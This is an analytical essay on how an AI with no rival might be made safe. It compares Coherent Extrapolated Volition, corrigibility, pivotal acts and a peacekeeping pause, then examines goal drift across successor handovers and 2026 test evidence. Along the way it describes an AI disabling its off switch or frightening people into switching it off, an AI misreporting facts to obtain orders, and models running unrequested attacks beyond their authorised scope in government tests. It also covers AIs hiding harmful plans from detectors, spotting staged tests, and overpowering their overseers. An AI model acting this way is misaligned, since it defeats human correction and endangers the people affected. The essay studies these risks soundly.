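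A government that wanted more than this would soon need technology that doesn't exist yet. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo points out that nuclear verification also took years of work by scientists, engineers and diplomats. Amodo calls for many more teams to design ways of checking specific claims about AI, and for an independent group to try to defeat these methods and publish its failures as well as successes.

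Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, says that research on verifying an AI treaty is short of money and skilled people, and that mainland China has essentially no community working on it. Plan A has its inspection system in place in early 2030. If the equipment takes two years to develop, engineers would have to start by early 2028. Chinese officials would also have to trust equipment that Chinese engineers had little part in designing.

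## What would make an AI with no rival safe?

If governments don't agree to hold AI back, or their agreement collapses, people may have to live with an AI that nobody can stop. The table sets out four proposals for making such an AI safe.

| Proposal | What must be true of the AI | Who commands it | How people correct a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on what humanity would want after reflection | It predicts those wishes correctly | Nobody, once it starts | The AI has to find the mistake itself |
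| Defer to people | It accepts correction even when it could refuse | Whoever has the authority to give orders | They order a change |
| Stop all other AI projects in one act | It can do one enormous task without doing other harm | The team that built it | They have to find the mistake before the act |
| Keep the peace while people wait | It enforces a few rules and never exceeds them | A victorious country or a coalition | The major powers agree to change the rules |

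### Acting on what people would want

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who must choose between two boxes and wants the one with a diamond in it. He asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Anyone who knew this and gave him box A would be obeying Fred without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew the facts.

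He wanted a superintelligence to do the same for everyone. It would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had "grown up farther together". It would act where these improved wishes agreed.

The AI would weigh how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a weak, confused preference held by 60 percent of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 percent. It would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose the AI predicted that our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand today. It shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake on those grounds, but it should probably stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake we have. If people's wishes were too inconsistent or unpredictable, an AI early in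 its development would ask a programmer for help or shut itself down rather than guess.

The programmers would have no more say than anyone else, which is a great advantage over an AI that obeys its owner. But people would find it very hard to check the AI's conclusions. Fred can open box B and see the diamond, but nobody can observe what eight billion people would want after centuries of reflection. If a woman objected to something the AI did, it could reply that a wiser version of her would approve.

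Yudkowsky sees the danger in people overriding each other's decisions. He thinks a friend should respect someone's decision if that person has heard the argument and still disagrees, and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to know better. He makes an exception for AI because a genie that warned someone a wish would kill him, and then granted it, would be little better than a murderer. The exception makes sense only if the AI can predict people's wishes far more reliably than a politician can.

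### Could it correct itself?

Yudkowsky expected the programmers to make mistakes, so he proposed this rule only as a starting point. The AI would use it to work out what people would want the AI to be. They might want a different rule or a constitution, or they might want no AI at all, in which case it would shut down. He contrasted this with giving an AI ten commandments. If the programmers forgot to include liberty, the AI might keep everyone safe by locking them up, and it would have no reason to change.

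For the same reason, he rejected a simpler rule under which the AI would give each person what that person would want. That rule would permanently fix the programmers' decisions about who counts as a person and how one person's wishes may affect another's. It might also harm babies, because nothing in a six-month-old's mind amounts to a wish to become an adult. People who started with a shared rule could later choose the individual one, but they couldn't then return to the shared rule.

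This escape route is weak because the AI has to rely on its predictions of people's wishes to check whether those predictions are wrong. If its method overlooks how much people want to be left alone, the AI will interfere too much. When it then considers whether people would want it to interfere less, it will use the same faulty method and conclude that they wouldn't.

An outside check could help, but it could also make mistakes. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant, broad-minded person who would approve or reject the predicted future. But an American from 1800 might have rejected the America of 2000 after seeing interracial marriages, and a modern judge might reject a good future for equally bad reasons. The judge could also approve a bad one. If one design in five is good, and the judge approves 90 percent of good designs and 20 percent of bad ones, only about 53 percent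 of the approved designs would be good.

Cortese (2014) argues in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion* that the plan would be wrong even if it worked, because no single agent should decide humanity's fate. Yudkowsky answers that the AI might set only a few background rules, and that people could take over by voting directly as they became wiser. But the AI would decide when they were wise enough to do so.

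Cortese would instead have the AI raise people's intelligence to match its own before each improvement to itself. He thinks the AI then wouldn't need a goal that survives repeated self-improvement, but it seems that it still would, because it would have to keep wanting to wait for people. Waiting would also become a heavy burden, since, as Cortese points out, an AI can rewrite its software much more easily than people can safely change their brains.

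By 2022 Yudkowsky no longer thought this should be anyone's first project. He wrote that human values were too complicated to teach an AI on the first try, and that people wouldn't get a second try if a very powerful AI went wrong.

### Letting people correct it

A corrigible AI doesn't need to understand everything people value. If it closed half the world's farms to protect the rivers, people could tell it to stop, and it would obey even if it still thought the closures were right. An AI that acted on its own idea of what people want would stop only if people persuaded it that the closures were wrong.

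Deference is valuable even when the AI is quite good at its work. If a dominant AI has a 10 percent chance of making a serious mistake in any year, it has an 88 percent chance of making at least one within 20 years. If it remains willing to accept correction, people may be able to repair each mistake that leaves them alive and able to notice it. Otherwise, a single mistake could last indefinitely.

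It is hard to specify what such an AI should want. Suppose it assigns a value of 10 to delivering a cup of coffee and 0 to being switched off first. It then has a reason to disable its off switch. Its designers could raise the value of being switched off to 12, but then it would try to get people to switch it off, perhaps by frightening them. If they made both values 10, it would have no reason to resist being switched off, but also no reason to repair a broken switch or to give its successor one.

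Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that MIRI's researchers had looked for a consistent formula under which an AI would accept a shutdown but never try to bring one about, and that they hadn't found one. He compared instilling corrigibility, or willingness to be corrected, to training a system to answer 555 to 222 + 222 when it otherwise understands arithmetic. The system might give this answer in training, but its general understanding of arithmetic would work against the exception on new problems.

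The comparison is too pessimistic in one respect. A general who retires when an elected government tells him to hasn't made a reasoning error, because he may think the government is wrong and still care about its right to decide. Today's AIs learn from examples and feedback rather than from one formula, so training may be able to produce similar deference even though no one has a formula for it. But without a formula, nobody can inspect a design and show that the AI will still defer when it is much more capable.

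Obedience is also not enough if the AI controls what its commanders know. An AI that wanted to close the farms could get the order to do so by falsely reporting that the rivers were dying. A safe AI therefore has to tell people the truth, including facts that would lead them to stop it.

If an AI with no rival deferred perfectly, whoever commanded it would have no rival, and a few people could use it to seize power. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". People depend on a model that capable to refuse some orders. But if it accepts any retraining, a dictator can retrain it to stop refusing and then give the order.

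### Stopping every other project

Even a perfectly corrigible AI wouldn't prevent somebody else from building a dangerous one. Yudkowsky expected that two years after the leading project became able to destroy the world, five others would be too. If each of those five independently had a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 67 percent.

He therefore thought the first project must use its AI for a "pivotal act", a single act large enough to stop the other projects. His usual example is destroying all the world's GPUs. He doesn't recommend this, but uses it to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be. The AI would need to be safe only for this task, so its developers wouldn't have to teach it all of human values.

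But an AI that could find and destroy every GPU on Earth would also be powerful enough to kill everyone. Its plan would depend on things that people hadn't been able to work out, so they couldn't check the plan properly before it began. Yudkowsky doubts that any weaker, safer AI could keep other projects from destroying the world a year later.

Andrew Critch argues against planning such an act in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction and that some project will probably build an unsafe one if the world allows it, but he disagrees that the first company to build a safe AGI should therefore attack the rest. Before it has AGI, the company will probably have other surprising technology to show influential outsiders, who could then help regulate AI.

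Critch thinks a company's intention to attack would do harm for years before any attack. The company would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as opponents. These employees would find it hard to cooperate with other institutions and might come to distrust new colleagues. Once they had a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them. Other companies would hear about the plan from former employees, fear for their own safety and race harder.

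He thinks humanity should be able to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, for example with a non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse, but he objects to AI companies planning to do it themselves.

Some readers replied that this helps only if other institutions will act. A company that can't persuade the United Nations to care about AI gains nothing by saying that the job belongs to the United Nations. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a company has a 70 percent chance of making its own AI safe, but planning an attack starts a race that cuts the chance to 50 percent. If the attack would work 90 percent of the time, the plan succeeds 45 percent of the time. Without the plan, the company needs outsiders to stop the dangerous projects. If they have a chance r of doing so, the company succeeds with probability 0.7r, which is better than 0.45 only if r is above about 64 percent. Critch and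 Yudkowsky could agree about the harm done by intending an attack and still disagree about the plan, because they have such different expectations of governments.

If a company destroyed governments' chips, those governments would treat it as an enemy, and it would also have to hold them off. It would then be ruling the world, at least where force was concerned, whether or not it had intended to.

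In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch suggests that many people and institutions could change humanity's course through a series of smaller acts. This would require more coordination but carry less extreme risk. They have good reason to start early, because they could do little once one AI could overrule them.

### Keeping the peace, then waiting

David Matolcsi, who works at the European AI Office but was giving his personal views, said in 2026 that he would prefer countries to stop developing more capable AI now. If they don't, he wants them to stop, at the latest, when one country or coalition has a near-monopoly on force worldwide. Nobody would then have to keep building better AI out of fear of a rival.

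In his proposal, many AIs, each roughly as capable as a human expert, would keep the peace. They would watch for anyone secretly building superintelligence or weapons of mass destruction, and prevent the major powers from invading one another. Otherwise, countries would govern themselves. The AIs would need enough force to stop a country from leaving the agreement and disabling them. They might keep that force until all the major powers agreed either to let people build superintelligence again or to switch off the AIs.

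Matolcsi mainly argues that keeping the peace requires less wisdom and less perfect alignment than building successors. He says there are people he would trust to enforce these few rules even if somebody made a billion copies of them. He thinks AIs about as thoughtful and well-meaning as the average researcher at an AI company could do it too, with some checks and balances. He would be much more frightened of letting the same AIs decide whether it was safe to build something smarter and then make sure it was aligned.

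Successors would have to be wise enough to build safe successors of their own, and so on up to the limits of intelligence. Along the way, AIs might start to think in concepts people couldn't follow. They might also become so persuasive that no one could take impartial advice from them. A peacekeeping AI would never have to solve these problems.

He is probably right that the job takes less wisdom, since finding a forbidden data centre is easier than deciding what kind of mind should shape the distant future. But the peacekeepers would have the weapons and surveillance to take over the world, so they would have to be just as reliable about using them only for that job. They would also face hard cases that their rules didn't settle, such as whether to intervene if a hospital used a powerful AI to design a treatment that could be turned into a weapon.

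One reader argued that people's fate would already be settled by then, because AIs that can be trusted with so much force could also be trusted to manage further progress, and if they can't be trusted, people are doomed anyway. Matolcsi replied that the two tasks are very different. People make this distinction with one another, as a bank may trust a guard with its vault without wanting him to run the bank.

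### Stagnation, drift and entrenched rulers

The most obvious danger of a long pause is that it might never end. Matolcsi suggests setting deadlines in advance, so that people might, for example, build more capable AI after 100 years and send a ship to colonise another star after 200, unless 80 percent of the population voted against it. This guards strongly against stagnation, since the next step would go ahead even if 79 percent opposed it. He adds that if later generations never felt ready for superintelligence, perhaps they shouldn't build it. Human-level AIs might eventually invent nearly all the technology a good future needs.

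That might satisfy someone who cares mainly about the distant future, but it is less comforting for people who would die of diseases that a superintelligence might have cured decades earlier.

The peacekeepers' goals might also change over a century. Matolcsi thought it would be very surprising if AIs too unwise to stop their own goals from drifting could have guided an intelligence explosion safely. This is a good answer to anyone who would rather have the same AIs take on the harder job of guiding an explosion right away, but it doesn't show that drift is unlikely.

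A third reader feared that the dominant party would care more about keeping its power than about improving the world, especially if it were made up of today's political leaders or the heads of AI companies. This reader would rather trust a reflective AI. Matolcsi hopes for the broadest possible coalition, fair terms for countries that hold out, and a right for everyone to leave their country. But a ruler who controlled the peacekeepers could ignore the terms and the deadlines. The proposal works against entrenched rulers only if the AIs would refuse to help them, so whoever sets the AIs' rules has to require that refusal before the pause begins.

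It is also unclear how long a pause should last. In *AI 2040*, governments spend at least five years studying expert-level AIs before handing control to them. A reader who favoured something similar thought such study could show that the AIs weren't plotting against people, but doubted that a longer pause would make it easier to align an incomprehensibly greater mind. Matolcsi replied that five to ten years, about two election cycles, is too short for most people to understand and consent to such a change.

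He would rather let a generation or two grow up in a richer and safer world. They might then use a moderate amount of genetic engineering to make their children smarter, wiser and happier, and a later generation might start to merge with machines. He prefers this because people have long experience of raising children who go on to change the culture, but no experience of creating a mind far beyond their own.

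### Twenty handovers

If AIs build their own successors, their goals have to survive every handover. Suppose each generation has a 98 percent chance of preserving the intended goals, independently of the others. The chance that they survive 20 generations is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

So the goals have about a one in three chance of being lost along the way, even though each handover looks quite safe. The table shows how that chance depends on the reliability of each handover.

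| Chance of success at each handover | 5 handovers | 20 handovers | 50 handovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 36% |
| 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 78% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

To have a 99 percent chance of surviving 20 handovers, the goals would need a 99.95 percent chance at each one.

The total risk depends heavily on whether handovers fail independently. If the 2 percent is the chance that the alignment method has a basic flaw, and a sound method works every time, then 20 handovers are no more dangerous than one. But alignment may also get harder as the AIs become more capable. If the chance of failure began at 2 percent and grew by a tenth with each handover, it would be 12 percent at the last one, and the goals would have only about a 30 percent chance of surviving all 20.

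People could improve these odds by finding and repairing failures. If they repaired half of them, the chance of surviving 20 handovers at 98 percent each would rise from 67 to 82 percent, and if they repaired nine in ten, it would rise to 96 percent. But an AI whose goals have changed may resist attempts to change them back, so repair works only if the AI still accepts correction after its other goals have changed.

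A peacekeeping AI has an advantage here, because people could run the same model for decades without building a successor. It would still have to learn about new weapons and new ways of hiding them, and what it learned might change how it behaved.

### How reliable is training today?

Nobody has measured how well an AI's goals survive when it builds a more capable successor. But developers can test whether their current models stay within the limits of a task, and in 2026 the most capable ones often didn't. In September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

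The UK's AI Security Institute had similar trouble with a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, which it tested in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed an attack nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task, in 29.2 percent of runs. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 percent.

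The difference may reflect the newer model's greater skill at finishing attacks that the older one also started, rather than less willingness to respect limits. Even so, it weakens the hope that AIs will become safer as they improve, because the same tendency to go too far does more damage in a more capable model. The tests also deliberately removed a safeguard, so they don't measure how often the released model would go too far.

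OpenAI's decision is also encouraging because the company's tests found the fault and it was able to keep the model from the public. But a dominant AI might pass the tests by hiding such a fault, and nobody could withdraw it afterwards.

Many plans rely on AIs to do much of the alignment research, since human researchers may be too slow. The evidence so far suggests that AIs are better at carrying out research than at judging it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

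Two cases are very few, and neither bears directly on alignment research. But poor judgement would probably matter more there, because people may have no test that would expose a subtle error in an AI's method for keeping its successor honest, whereas anyone can time a program that an AI has tried to make faster.

AI companies still correct a lot of this work. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But according to Help Net Security, humans had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. AIs aligning a long series of successors by themselves would have to work without that help.

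### Why good behaviour may not last

Better results on today's models would be reassuring only if a dominant AI resembled those models in the ways that matter. Suppose an AI never misbehaved in 10,000 tests. If the tests were a fair sample of the situations it would face, developers could be 95 percent confident that it would misbehave less than 0.03 percent of the time. Over a million important decisions, it could still misbehave in up to 300.

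Tests probably wouldn't show how an AI would behave once it could overpower the people who run it. Until then, it has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are, because they would retrain it or switch it off if it didn't. Yudkowsky points out that its first real opportunity to overpower them may come only when it is already dangerous. Researchers can stage a false opportunity, but a clever AI may recognise it as a test.

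Training can also hide a problem. If developers train an AI until a detector finds no harmful plans, the AI may have stopped making such plans or learned to make them in a form the detector misses, and the test result would be the same in either case.

Yudkowsky's main precedent is human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to leave as many descendants as possible, and for a very long time their desires served that end fairly well. Then people invented contraception, and many now choose to have few children or none. Their new abilities let them satisfy the same desires in ways that natural selection had never tested. An AI that became much more capable might similarly satisfy its goals in ways its developers had never seen.

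Evolution is a single example, and developers, unlike evolution, can watch how their models behave and adjust their methods. Recent history gives some reason for hope. Researchers in 2015 could hardly have designed a way to train GPT-4 to be helpful, because almost nobody foresaw what kind of system it would be. They learned how by trying things on weaker models and correcting what went wrong. If AI improves gradually, each model will differ only slightly from the last one developers tested.

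But they could learn like this only because their failures did limited damage and they could always try again. To keep learning this way, people would have to give an AI more power in small steps that they could reverse. The last step is the only one they couldn't reverse, because after it nobody could overrule the AI.
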